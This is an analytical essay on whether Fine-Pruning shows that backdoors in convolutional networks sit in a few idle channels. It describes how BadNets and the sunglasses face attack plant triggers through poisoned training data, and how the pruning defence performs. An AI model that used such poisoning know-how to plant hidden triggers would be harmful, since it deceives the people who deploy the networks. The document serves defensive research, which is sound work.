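# Dormant-neuron pruning as evidence that backdoors live in few convolutional channels

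## What are backdoors, channels and dormant neurons?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs, so the backdoor is hard to find by testing. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) disabled or weakened backdoors in three networks, for faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, by deleting channels, starting with those that ordinary inputs left idle. Channels are the units of a convolutional network that each respond to one learned feature. If deleting idle channels removes a backdoor, is the backdoor located in those few channels?

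This evidence alone does not show that backdoors live in few convolutional channels. The three backdoors did depend on channels that were quiet on ordinary data, but they failed only after the researchers had deleted most of a layer (between 68% and 82%). The researchers then built backdoors that use active channels, so a backdoor does not need quiet ones.

### A pair of sunglasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face recognition, where a network takes a photograph and picks one name from a fixed list. One of their triggers was a picture of purple sunglasses from the Internet. To make a poisoned training image, they pasted the sunglasses onto somebody's face, replacing the pixels beneath and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. They labelled the image with the name of a target person, regardless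 of who was in it.

The attacker does not need to tamper with the training itself. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels, and because the labels now identify anyone wearing these glasses as the target, the network learns that false rule too. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) point out in *BadNets* that an attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger, but the customer usually fixes the architecture in advance. The trigger detector therefore has to fit into the weights of the network the customer asked for. Chen and colleagues needed only 57 sunglasses images, alongside a training set of around 600,000, for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time.

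Liu and colleagues rebuilt this attack for their experiments. They used 100 images of each of 1,283 people, trained on 90% of the images, and pasted the sunglasses onto the faces of 180 randomly chosen people. In their illustration, the trained network identifies the actor Mark Wahlberg, wearing the sunglasses, as the actress A.J. Cook.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that a backdoored network classifies correctly, here 97.8%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it classifies as the attacker's target, here 100%. An attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy matters because a customer who has only clean images to test with will accept a model that scores well on them.

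The traffic-sign attack needs a different formula because it has no target and any wrong answer counts as a success. Liu and colleagues define its success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. Their backdoored detector had 85% clean accuracy and a 99.2% success rate, so it classified fewer than one in a hundred triggered signs correctly.

### Channels and their average activation

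A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The results from one filter, arranged by position, form a grid called a channel (or feature map). The first layer of the digit recogniser in *BadNets* has 16 filters of 5 by 5 weights. Each filter uses its 25 weights to turn an image of 28 by 28 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 numbers.

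Each filter in a deeper layer takes input from all the channels of the previous layer. In AlexNet, which Liu and colleagues used for speech, the last convolutional layer has 256 channels. A separate filter produces each one, spanning 3 by 3 positions across 384 incoming channels, which gives it 3,456 weights. Early filters tend to detect edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into more complex shapes.

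Most of these networks pass every sum through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so −1.2 becomes 0 and 0.4 stays 0.4. A channel can therefore be off, meaning zero at every position, for an image that contains nothing its filter responds to.

Suppose a channel has only four positions, and a defender runs three clean images through the network:

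| Clean image | Sums before ReLU | Outputs after ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.2, 0.4, −0.3, −2.0 | 0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| Second | −0.9, −1.5, −0.2, −0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.8, −0.5, −1.1, −0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |

The channel's average activation is the grand total divided by the number of outputs, so it is 1.2 / 12 = 0.1. Suppose the same channel outputs 6 at every position whenever a face wears the attacker's sunglasses. The defender still measures an average of 0.1, because none of the defender's images contains the sunglasses. The pruning defence of Liu and colleagues is meant to remove such channels. They run clean images through the network, record each channel's average activation, and delete channels one by one, starting with the lowest average, until clean accuracy falls below a set limit.

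Liu and colleagues use "pruning a neuron" to mean reducing a layer's output channels by one, as they state in a footnote. The term can be confusing because, strictly, each position in the grid is a neuron. But all the neurons in a channel share one filter, as Gu and colleagues note, so it is natural to delete the filter, which removes the whole grid.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. They argue that later layers encode features sparsely, so pruning there affects the network's behavior more. An early channel that detects vertical edges contributes a little to nearly every decision, while a late channel may respond to something as specific as one shape of glasses. If a single channel represents the trigger, the last convolutional layer is a sensible place to look for it.

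### What counts as dormant

Liu and colleagues define a neuron as dormant if its output equals zero, but their procedure does not use this definition. It ranks channels by average activation and prunes them from the lowest up, with no rule to stop once no channels with a zero average remain. The channel in the table is active on two images out of three, yet it would be among the first pruned in a layer where most channels average 2 or 3. In practice, a dormant channel is one whose average activation on clean data is zero or close to it.

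The difference between the two meanings matters because an average doesn't show how a channel's activity is distributed across images. A channel that puts out 0.1 on every image has the same average as one that puts out 5 on 2% of the images and nothing on the rest. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, a channel that averages 10 on the photographs of one person and zero on everybody else's would have an overall average below 0.008, assuming equally many photographs per person. It would look almost inactive, though the network may need it to recognise that person. Even if removing it made the network fail on every test image of that person, clean accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, again assuming equal numbers of images. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018) cites earlier work in which deleting class-specific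 features left overall accuracy almost unchanged but could badly reduce accuracy on the class concerned. A backdoor channel is similarly specialised, but what it responds to never appears in the clean data.

Later work has kept the ranking and varied the cut-off. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which tests a new attack against this defence, removes the 20% of channels with the lowest mean absolute activation in each selected layer. A fixed quota like this labels some channels "dormant" in any network, even one where every channel is active. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) prunes between 10% and 95% of the neurons, choosing the largest cut that keeps performance on clean data within 2.5% of the baseline.

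Research on reinforcement learning, where neurons that stop responding can hamper further learning, defines dormancy more carefully. *PRIME* (2026) divides a neuron's mean absolute activation by the average for its layer and calls the neuron dormant if the ratio is at or below a chosen threshold. This accounts for differences in overall activation between layers. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that even an activation near zero does not establish that a neuron is inactive. Its stricter term, "silent", also requires a zero gradient, so training has no signal to change the neuron. These definitions don't come from work on backdoors, but the objection applies there too, because a channel's low average activation on one set of inputs may depend on those inputs as much as on the channel.

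### Idle channels in networks nobody attacked

Engineers were deleting idle channels to make networks smaller and faster before anyone thought of it as a defence. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) explain that ReLU lets channels act as feature detectors, so a channel with small output is probably unimportant for the task. Mean activation was one of several scores they tried, and it was a useful guide to which channels a network could spare, but their own score worked better. It multiplies a channel's activation by the gradient of the network's error with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the error would change if the channel were removed.

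How much idleness is there in an honest network? Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, measured it in VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the last convolutional layer, 93.19% of the outputs were zero on average. They then trimmed that layer from 512 channels to 390 in six rounds, along with more than half of the fully connected layer after it, and retrained after each round. The share of images for which the right label was among the network's top five guesses went from 88.44% to 89.79%. (The extra training may deserve some of the credit for the rise.)

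The 93% is the share of outputs that are zero across all positions and images. It does not mean that 93% of the channels are silent. The channel in the table above has zeros in ten of its twelve outputs (83%), yet it still responds to two of the three images.

Mehta and colleagues counted channels that are off altogether in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by a learned factor. In their layer-by-layer counts, a channel was inactive if its factor was below 0.001 after training. Setting the inactive channels to zero did not change the test error. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 99% of the channels in the last convolutional layer were inactive, and the network still classified about 93% of the test images correctly. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, only 292 channels were inactive in the whole network, about 7% of the 4,224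 that Molchanov and colleagues count in that architecture.

The number of inactive channels depends as much on how a network is trained as on its task. Mehta and colleagues trained a smaller network of their own on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, using two common optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. With Adam, 55% of the channels in the last convolutional layer were inactive at a setting that gave close to its best accuracy. With plain stochastic gradient descent and moderate regularisation, only 1% to 2% were. Their explanation is that a channel which responds to few images gets few corrections from the task, while regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero, acts on it at every step. If that pull is strong enough, the channel becomes inactive. Adam tends to produce more of these selective channels. Without regularisation, they found almost no inactive channels.

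A defender who finds half of a suspect network's last layer idle has therefore learned very little. The idle channels may hold a backdoor, or they may result from training with Adam on an easy task. Networks without backdoors also often keep working after most of a layer is deleted, so that result is weak evidence of a backdoor too.

### Concentration and dormancy

"The backdoor lives in a few idle channels" combines two claims. The first, concentration, is that only a few channels carry the backdoor, so deleting them would stop the trigger from working. The second, dormancy, is that the channels carrying the backdoor are inactive on clean data.

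A backdoor could be concentrated without being dormant, or the reverse. In a layer of 100 channels, a concentrated backdoor might depend on three of the busiest, which respond to every face but far more strongly to the sunglasses. This is possible because ReLU sets no upper limit on a channel's output. A defender who deletes idle channels first will ruin the network's clean accuracy before reaching those three. A dormant backdoor might instead be spread over sixty idle channels, each of which nudges the answer slightly towards the target, with no small group of them indispensable. Deleting idle channels would eventually remove it, but a defender who saw only the end of the pruning might well conclude, wrongly, that the last few channels deleted had contained the whole backdoor.

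Published defences treat the claim that backdoors are concentrated in a few neurons differently from the claim that those neurons are dormant on clean data. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports success after pruning only about 1% of a network's neurons, which is evidence for concentration in the networks it tested. But it selects neurons by how differently they respond to benign and poisoned inputs, and a neuron can respond differently whether or not it is dormant on clean images. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls it a fact that backdoors are concentrated in a few neurons, and only a hypothesis that they gather among weights inactive on clean data. Calling concentration a fact is too confident as a general statement, given how much of the layer Liu and colleagues had to delete.

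Caution about dormancy is more justified. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists dormancy on clean data as one of several signals that defenders have used to find backdoor neurons. Another is sensitivity to adversarial noise, small disturbances that the defender designs to do the most damage. A third is the change in a neuron's activation when the trigger appears. This is the most direct signal, but a defender can't measure it without the trigger. Dormancy requires by far the least computation, since the defender only has to run clean images through the network once.

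## What first suggested that backdoors use idle channels?

The idea came from *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues looked inside two networks they had backdoored, a digit recogniser and a traffic-sign detector. In the detector, they found channels that seemed to switch on only when the trigger was in the picture. Amplifying those channels made the trigger do more damage, which is good evidence that they helped carry the backdoor. The evidence that they were idle on clean images is weaker, and the amplification experiment gives a reason to doubt that they were idle.

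### Filters for a bright pixel

The digit recogniser classifies small grey images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Gu and colleagues used two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. In the attack they analysed, the trigger makes the network add one to its answer, so that it reads a triggered 3 as a 4. The backdoored network gave the attacker's answer on all but 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor.

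Gu and colleagues showed the 16 first-layer filters as images for both triggers and highlighted those that appeared dedicated to recognising the trigger. They took these filters as a sign that deeper layers would encode the trigger in few channels, then looked for such channels in the traffic-sign detector.

A filter can look like a trigger detector and still respond to many clean digits, because a filter that detects a bright pixel in the corner also passes over the digit in the middle. Suppose a 5×5 filter has a central weight of 1, surrounding weights of −0.1 each, and a bias of zero. An isolated bright pixel of value 1 gives an output of 1. Inside a thick stroke, where all 25 pixels are bright, the sum is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, which ReLU turns into 0. But at the tip of a thin stroke, where the central pixel has four bright neighbours, the output is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Gu and colleagues did not report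 how strongly the highlighted filters responded to clean images, or whether the backdoor still worked without them.

This attack also needs more than a trigger detector. To label a 3 as a 4 and a 7 as an 8, the network must still recognise the digit, so triggered images must still use the channels that recognise digits. Gu and colleagues describe an idealised version made of three networks: one that classifies digits correctly, a copy with shifted labels, and a third that detects the trigger and chooses between the other two. The highlighted filters could do part of the third network's job, but they could not contain the whole backdoor.

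### Three groups of channels in a traffic-sign detector

The second network was Faster-RCNN, a standard system for finding and classifying objects. Five convolutional layers extract features from the photograph, a small network uses them to propose regions that may contain a sign, and three fully connected layers classify each region. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To poison an image, they pasted a yellow square onto the bottom of the sign, scaled in proportion to the sign so that it looked the size of a Post-it note, and gave the image a random wrong label.

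The resulting network correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of triggered ones. A network without the backdoor scored 90.0% and 82.0%, so the yellow square alone lowers accuracy somewhat, presumably because it covers part of the sign.

This time Gu and colleagues found no early filters dedicated to the trigger. They suggest this is partly because the signs, and the yellow squares on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build up its trigger detector over several layers. Pretraining may also matter. The training instructions that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published with their code (which differs slightly from the version in the paper) start with a network already trained on ImageNet, whose early filters may already respond to a yellow square.

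Gu and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer, conv5, which has 256 channels. They averaged each channel's activations over clean images and over triggered images, then subtracted the clean average from the triggered one. They saw three distinct groups of channels that "are activated if and only if the backdoor is present in the image", and reported that the trigger did not affect the other channels.

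The maps do not fully support either statement. "If and only if" applies to every image, but a channel with a low average may still respond strongly to a few. In the journal version that Gu and colleagues published in 2019, the colour scale runs to 50, so an average of 0.4 is also hard to tell from zero. The scale for the differences in that version extends to about −20, which suggests that some channels became less active when the trigger appeared. One would expect this if the square hides features that those channels normally detect.

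Gu and colleagues also picked out the three groups by eye, without a numerical threshold. They don't report matching maps for an honestly trained network given the same yellow square, and some of that network's channels may respond to the square too. Later work measures the contrast more carefully. For example, *Preactivation distributions expose backdoor neurons* compares the whole distribution of a neuron's values on benign and poisoned data.

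### Amplifying the channels

In the next experiment, Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the backdoored US detector and adapts it to Swedish traffic signs, which fall into five classes. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and trains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. This common way of reusing a network is called transfer learning. The channels that responded to the yellow square therefore survive, although none of the Swedish training images contain this trigger.

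The Swedish network adapted from the backdoored US one classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of signs with the yellow-square trigger, a fall of 13.3 percentage points. In a Swedish network adapted from a US one without a backdoor, the yellow square reduced accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the channels they had identified on US signs also fired on triggered Swedish signs.

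Channels that the new classifier never learned to use probably cause errors because the weights leading out of them stay close to their random starting values. A channel that stays at zero throughout training sends no signal for adjusting those weights. When the trigger switches the channel on, it feeds arbitrary numbers into the classifier, which then makes mistakes of no particular kind.

Gu and colleagues reasoned that stronger activations in these channels should make the trigger more harmful without much effect on clean images. They multiplied the channels' input weights in the US network by a factor k and repeated the Swedish training for each value:

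| k | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

The trigger's effect, shown in the last column, more than doubles. When the researchers changed the channels, the network's behaviour on triggered images also changed. This is much better evidence that the channels contribute to the backdoor than the maps alone, which could show only a correlation between the channels and the trigger.

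But clean accuracy fell too, at every step. Between k = 1 and k = 100, accuracy on triggered signs fell by 30.8 points and accuracy on clean signs by 15.5, so about half of the extra damage had nothing to do with the trigger. Beyond k = 50 the two fell almost in parallel. (Gu and colleagues put the cost at k = 20 at 3% of clean accuracy, but their own figures show a loss of 6.6 points compared with k = 1, or 4.4 compared with the honest Swedish network.)

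Channels that were silent on clean Swedish signs should not have caused this loss, because multiplying zero by a hundred still gives zero. But the 2017 paper mentions multiplying only the input weights, which can switch a silent channel on. For example, if the weighted inputs add up to 0.5 and the bias is −0.8, the total is −0.3 and ReLU outputs zero. Multiplying only the weights by 10 raises the total to 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, which activates the channel. In the journal version, Gu and colleagues state that they also multiplied the biases. The total is then 5 − 8 = −3, and the channel stays off. Multiplying the weights and biases by the same positive number never changes the sign of the total, so a silent channel stays silent for every k.

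If the journal version describes the procedure correctly, at least some of the amplified channels were probably active on clean Swedish signs. Random differences between training runs could explain a small loss of accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain a drop at all six steps. The channels may have been inactive on the US signs where Gu and colleagues first identified them. If so, a defender whose clean images differ from the attacker's could rank the channels differently.

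The experiment is weaker evidence that the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels. Gu and colleagues did not amplify an equal number of other channels for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to the ones they chose. They also did not switch the three groups off. Amplifying a channel shows that it can influence the answer, but other channels might carry enough of the trigger to keep the backdoor working without it.

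### The spare-capacity hypothesis

In their 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *BadNets*, generalised from these observations. They argued that a backdoored network must have had "spare learning capacity", because it learns to misbehave on triggered inputs while still working normally on clean ones. They cited the traffic-sign maps as evidence that this capacity is in neurons that clean inputs leave dormant, which the attack "implicitly co-opted" to recognise the trigger. They saw the same pattern in their face and speech networks.

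The first part of this argument is sound. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined spare capacity exactly for problems with two labels. They start from a true classifier, which labels everything correctly, and a class of classifiers that the learner can choose from. The class can memorise k irrelevant sets if there are k non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in the class gives those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. The largest such k is the memorisation capacity.

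For a backdoor, the relevant sets consist of inputs with a trigger added. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the main results. If the capacity is zero, no attack of the kind defined can succeed. If it is at least one, a backdoor attack exists, and if it is at least k, an attacker can carry out k attacks at once, each with a different trigger.

Manoj and Blum analyze a case that closely resembles a dormant channel. Some features are zero in ordinary data, the trigger makes one of them nonzero, and the learner gives that feature enough weight to decide the answer. For example, suppose each input has three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with x₃ always zero in ordinary data, and the true label is the sign of 2x₁ − x₂. The trigger sets x₃ to 1, and training on poisoned data gives x₃ a weight of 10. The ordinary input (2, 5, 0) scores 4 − 5 = −1, while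 the triggered input (2, 5, 1) scores −1 + 10 = 9 and gets the opposite label. Deleting x₃ removes the backdoor without changing any prediction on ordinary data.

But a network can have the same capacity without any idle feature. Suppose it computes u = x₁ + x₃ and v = x₁ − x₃, and passes these on with x₂. The formula u + v − x₂ + 5(u − v) gives the same scores as before, because u + v equals 2x₁ and u − v equals 2x₃. Both u and v are 2 on the ordinary input, and they change to 3 and 1 on the triggered one. The backdoor now depends on the difference between two features that are active on ordinary data, and deleting either would spoil normal classification.

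Memorisation capacity is defined by which labels a classifier can produce, not how it computes them, so the definition does not distinguish between the two networks. A successful attack therefore shows that a network had room for a second rule, but not that the rule occupies idle channels. The evidence for that part of the hypothesis comes from the activation maps, which have limitations.

The maps did suggest a defence to try. In 2017, Gu and colleagues had already proposed finding the sections of a network that never activate during validation and inspecting their behaviour. Inspection is difficult because a defender without the trigger has no obvious way to make a silent channel respond and reveal what it detects. Liu and colleagues did something simpler and deleted the quietest channels, which doesn't require knowing what any of them does.

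## How many channels had to be pruned to remove the backdoor?

Liu and colleagues had to prune between 68% and 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer before the success rates of their three attacks fell sharply. In a layer of 256 channels, that would be about 174 to 210 channels. Clean accuracy was then still close to its original level. Only the face backdoor disappeared completely. After further pruning had lowered clean accuracy by 4%, the speech attack still worked on 13% of triggered recordings, and the traffic-sign attack had a success rate of 35%.

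### The pruning procedure

The defender has some clean validation data, which the attacker has never seen, but not the trigger. Step by step, the pruning defence works as follows:

1. Run the clean validation data through the network.
2. Average the activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
3. Delete the channel with the lowest average.
4. Measure the network's accuracy on the validation data again.
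5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next-lowest channel, until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

The defender needs to rank the channels only once. Channels in the same layer do not feed into each other, so deleting one leaves the average activations of the rest unchanged. This would not hold if the defender pruned several layers, because deleting a channel in an early layer alters the activations in later layers. The defence requires no training, so a customer who outsourced training for lack of computing power can still run it.

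Deleting the whole layer would stop any backdoor, because the classifier in all three networks depends on features that pass through it. With no channels left, the classifier could recognise neither the trigger nor anything else. The defence is useful only if the backdoor fails well before ordinary classification does, and that depends on the order in which the channels are pruned.

### Three phases of pruning

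Liu and colleagues observed that pruning went through roughly three phases. They first deleted channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which changed nothing. They then deleted channels that only triggered inputs activated, which weakened the attack without reducing clean accuracy. Finally, they reached channels that clean inputs used, and they stopped pruning as clean accuracy began to fall.

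An invented layer with seven channels shows how this looks in numbers. Suppose the defender has set the limit at 94% clean accuracy:

| Channel deleted | Average on clean inputs | Average on triggered inputs | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 98% | 100% |
| A | 0 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| C | 0.02 | 5 | 98% | 60% |
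| D | 0.03 | 7 | 98% | 2% |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 96% | 1% |
| F | 1.5 | 1.6 | 91% | 0% |
| G | 4.0 | 3.7 | Not deleted | Not deleted |

The defender can measure only the channels' average activations on clean inputs and the model's clean accuracy. The attack collapses when channel D is pruned, but clean accuracy is 98% both before and after. A defender who stopped after channel B would have removed two idle channels without losing accuracy, but the backdoor would still be fully working.

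In this example, C and D rank behind A and B because they respond very slightly to clean inputs. The ranking uses only clean inputs, so if C and D had averaged exactly zero, all four would have tied, their order would have been arbitrary, and the phases might have come in a different order. A long first phase in a real network could mean that the backdoor channels also respond a little to clean inputs and so come last among the quiet channels. It could also mean that they are mixed in with the useless channels, and the attack survives until the defender has deleted enough of the backdoor channels. The fall in attack success is not enough by itself to tell which happened.

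The second phase is still better evidence than activation maps. Liu and colleagues found channels in the face and speech networks that were active only with the trigger, but these channels might respond to the trigger without affecting the answer. Pruning tests this by switching them off. If the attack fails while clean accuracy holds, the deleted channels must include some that the attack needed but ordinary classification did not.

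### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

All three were baseline attacks, meaning the attacker poisons the training data in the ordinary way and takes no precautions against pruning. Liu and colleagues reproduced them from earlier work.

The face attack is targeted and uses sunglasses as its trigger. The network, DeepID, has three convolutional layers followed by two parallel branches that rejoin in the final fully connected layers. It was trained on about 115,000 images, by far the most of the three networks.

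For speech, the researchers used AlexNet, which was designed for photographs but can also process a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The network recognises spoken digits from 0 to 9. The trigger is a fixed pattern of noise added to the recording, and it is meant to make the network answer with the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. This attack is also targeted, although the target depends on the digit spoken. The researchers trained the network on 3,000 clean recordings, 300 of each digit, plus 300 noisy recordings with the attacker's labels. Before pruning, the network recognised 99% of clean test recordings, but the trigger worked on only 77%.

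The traffic-sign attack is the untargeted one. It uses Faster-RCNN, with the yellow Post-it note from *BadNets* as the trigger. There were 6,889 training images and 1,724 test images. The researchers added a copy of every training image with the trigger and a random wrong label, so half of the final training set was poisoned.

The table puts the three experiments side by side, with the results of pruning in the last two rows:

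| | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | DeepID | AlexNet | Faster-RCNN |
| Possible answers | 1,283 | 10 | 3 |
| Training inputs before poisoning | About 115,000 | 3,000 | 6,889 |
| Trigger | Sunglasses | Added noise | Post-it note |
| Attacker's goal | One chosen person | The next digit | Any wrong class |
| Clean accuracy before pruning | 97.8% | 99% | 85% |
| Attack success before pruning | 99% | 77% | 98% |
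| Attack success after a 4% loss of clean accuracy | 0% | 13% | 35% |

(The starting success rates vary slightly within the 2018 paper, which also gives 100% for faces and 99.2% for signs. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.)

### Deleting 68% to 82% of a layer

In each network, the success of the attack dropped sharply once the researchers had deleted enough channels. The fraction at which this happened ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across the three. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, as does the same layer in the traffic-sign detector that Gu and colleagues examined. For a layer of that size, the two ends of the range are:

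| Fraction deleted when the attack collapses | Channels deleted | Channels left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 174 | 82 |
| 0.82 | 210 | 46 |

The network still classified clean inputs nearly as well with less than a third of the layer left. Liu and colleagues note that networks without backdoors often survive such pruning too, so the relevant result for backdoors is that the attack stopped working before clean classification did.

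These percentages measure how far down the ranking a defender has to prune, not how many channels the backdoor uses. A different ranking can give a very different number. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) describes a defence that reconstructs an approximate trigger, then deletes the channels whose activation differs most between clean images and images with that trigger. In four backdoored networks, one of them trained on the YouTube faces, deleting at most 8% of the last convolutional layer cut attack success to below 1%. In a layer of 256 channels, that would be about 20 channels, compared with 174 or more in the 2018 experiments. The two figures are not directly comparable because the networks and triggers differed, but a defender who knows roughly what the trigger looks like can evidently skip many idle channels.

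A defender without the trigger can't see when the attack collapses, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Clean accuracy is about the same just before the collapse as just after it. It also wouldn't be safe to reuse the number of channels that worked for another network. A defender who pruned 174 of 256 channels on that basis would stop 36 channels too early in a network whose backdoor fails only once 82% of its channels are pruned.

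A defender without the trigger cannot measure attack success, so they use a limit on lost accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. They assume that by the time ordinary classification suffers, any channels serving only the backdoor have been removed. The researchers could check this assumption because they had the triggers and could plot attack success alongside clean accuracy. A real defender cannot check it, and must also choose the limit without knowing whether 4% is generous or too strict for their network.

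### What remained after a 4% loss of accuracy

A 4% loss of accuracy is large compared with the errors these networks made before pruning. If it means four percentage points, the face recogniser's error rate almost triples, from 2.2% to 6.2%. The error rate rises from 1% to 5% for spoken digits and from 15% to 19% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues added later, recovered most or all of this loss.

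Liu and colleagues describe the pruned networks as "immune to backdoor attacks". That is fair for the face recogniser, at least for impersonating the target, but too strong for the other two. An attacker who can make a voice system mishear one digit in eight in a chosen way, or disable a sign detector about a third of the time, still has a useful backdoor.

The 35% attack success rate for traffic signs comes from a formula for untargeted attacks that compares accuracy on triggered signs with accuracy on clean ones. After pruning, the detector's accuracy on clean signs is about 81%. A 35% success rate means that its accuracy on triggered signs is 65% of that, or about 53%, up from only 1–2% before pruning. It still gets 47% of triggered signs wrong, compared with 19% of clean ones.

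Some of those errors would happen without any backdoor. Applying the formula to the honestly trained detector in *BadNets* gives 1 − 82.0/90.0, an "attack success rate" of about 9%. The pruned detector's rate should therefore be compared with about 9% rather than zero, though the exact level may differ because Liu and colleagues trained their own detector. Against that baseline, pruning removed about 70% of the damage the backdoor had added, since the rate fell by 63 points out of a possible 89.

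### Why the three results differ

Why did pruning remove the face backdoor entirely, the speech backdoor mostly, and the traffic-sign backdoor only in part? Some of the difference comes from how each experiment counts a success. Suppose that pruning had destroyed all three backdoors, but that each trigger still confused the network enough to make it wrong on 30% of triggered inputs, with the errors spread evenly over the wrong answers. The measured success rates would then be:

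- For faces, 30% divided among 1,282 wrong names, or about 0.02%.
- For spoken digits, 30% divided among nine wrong digits, or about 3%.
- For traffic signs, every error counts. With clean accuracy at 81%, the formula gives 1 − 70/81, or about 14%.

So the same amount of confusion produces the same order as the real results, with faces lowest and signs highest, even though no backdoor remains. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about their later results for signs, saying that an untargeted attacker has an easier task because any mistake counts as a success.

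For the same reason, the 0% for faces shows only that the pruned network no longer identified people in sunglasses as the target. It may still have misidentified them, since the pasted sunglasses hide the eyes and a face recogniser might well confuse their wearers with one another. Measuring accuracy on triggered faces would have shown whether it did, and allowed a fairer comparison with the signs.

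Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the 13% in speech. Even if the pruned network had misclassified every triggered recording, errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits would match the attacker's chosen digit only 11% of the time. Always answering with the same digit would give about 10%. Real errors are not spread evenly, so these figures are only a guide. But a network that still classified about 95% of clean recordings correctly is unlikely to have done that badly on noisy ones, so it is more likely that part of the backdoor survived.

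The trigger may be the reason. Sunglasses and Post-it notes occupy one part of the picture, whereas noise added to a recording overlaps with the speech, and some speech sounds, such as the "s" in "six", somewhat resemble noise. The channels that respond to the trigger may therefore also respond to ordinary digits, which would raise their clean averages, and the defence would prune them late or not at all. This is plausible, but testing it would require attacking the same network again with a more localised trigger, such as a short beep after the digit.

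The small training set could also matter. The network had only 300 triggered recordings from which to learn a different answer for each digit, and it learned this rule imperfectly, with a starting success rate of 77%. With so few examples, training may have adjusted channels that already recognised digits instead of producing separate ones for the noise. One could equally argue that a poorly learned backdoor should be easier to remove. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the speech and face networks also differ in trigger, architecture and type of data.

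The speech attack's lower initial success rate does not explain the ranking. The speech attack kept 17% of its original success rate, the sign attack kept 36%, and the face attack kept none, so the order stays the same. Chance variation in the test set doesn't explain the ranking either. With 1,684 test recordings, the sampling error on the speech attack's final rate of 13% is only about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, far too little to bring it to the face attack's 0% or the sign attack's 35%.

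Liu and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the attacker's goal by also pruning a detector with a targeted backdoor, keeping the network, the signs and the trigger the same. Gu and colleagues had already built targeted versions of the traffic-sign attack, in which a stop sign with a trigger is classified as a speed-limit sign, but Liu and colleagues left these out because their other two attacks were already targeted. The untargeted attack is also the only one of the three on an object detector and the only one in which half the training images were poisoned, so the goal, the type of network and the share of poisoned images could each have contributed to the 35%.

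Liu and colleagues report only one baseline network per task, so their results don't show how much the outcome would change if the networks were retrained. In *NNoculation* (2020), Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, including all three of the 2018 researchers, trained a new face recogniser on the YouTube faces with a sunglasses trigger. Even with fine-tuning after pruning, the attack succeeded 30.12% of the time, down from 99.98%, and clean accuracy fell from 97.89% to 91.40%, a larger loss than in 2018.

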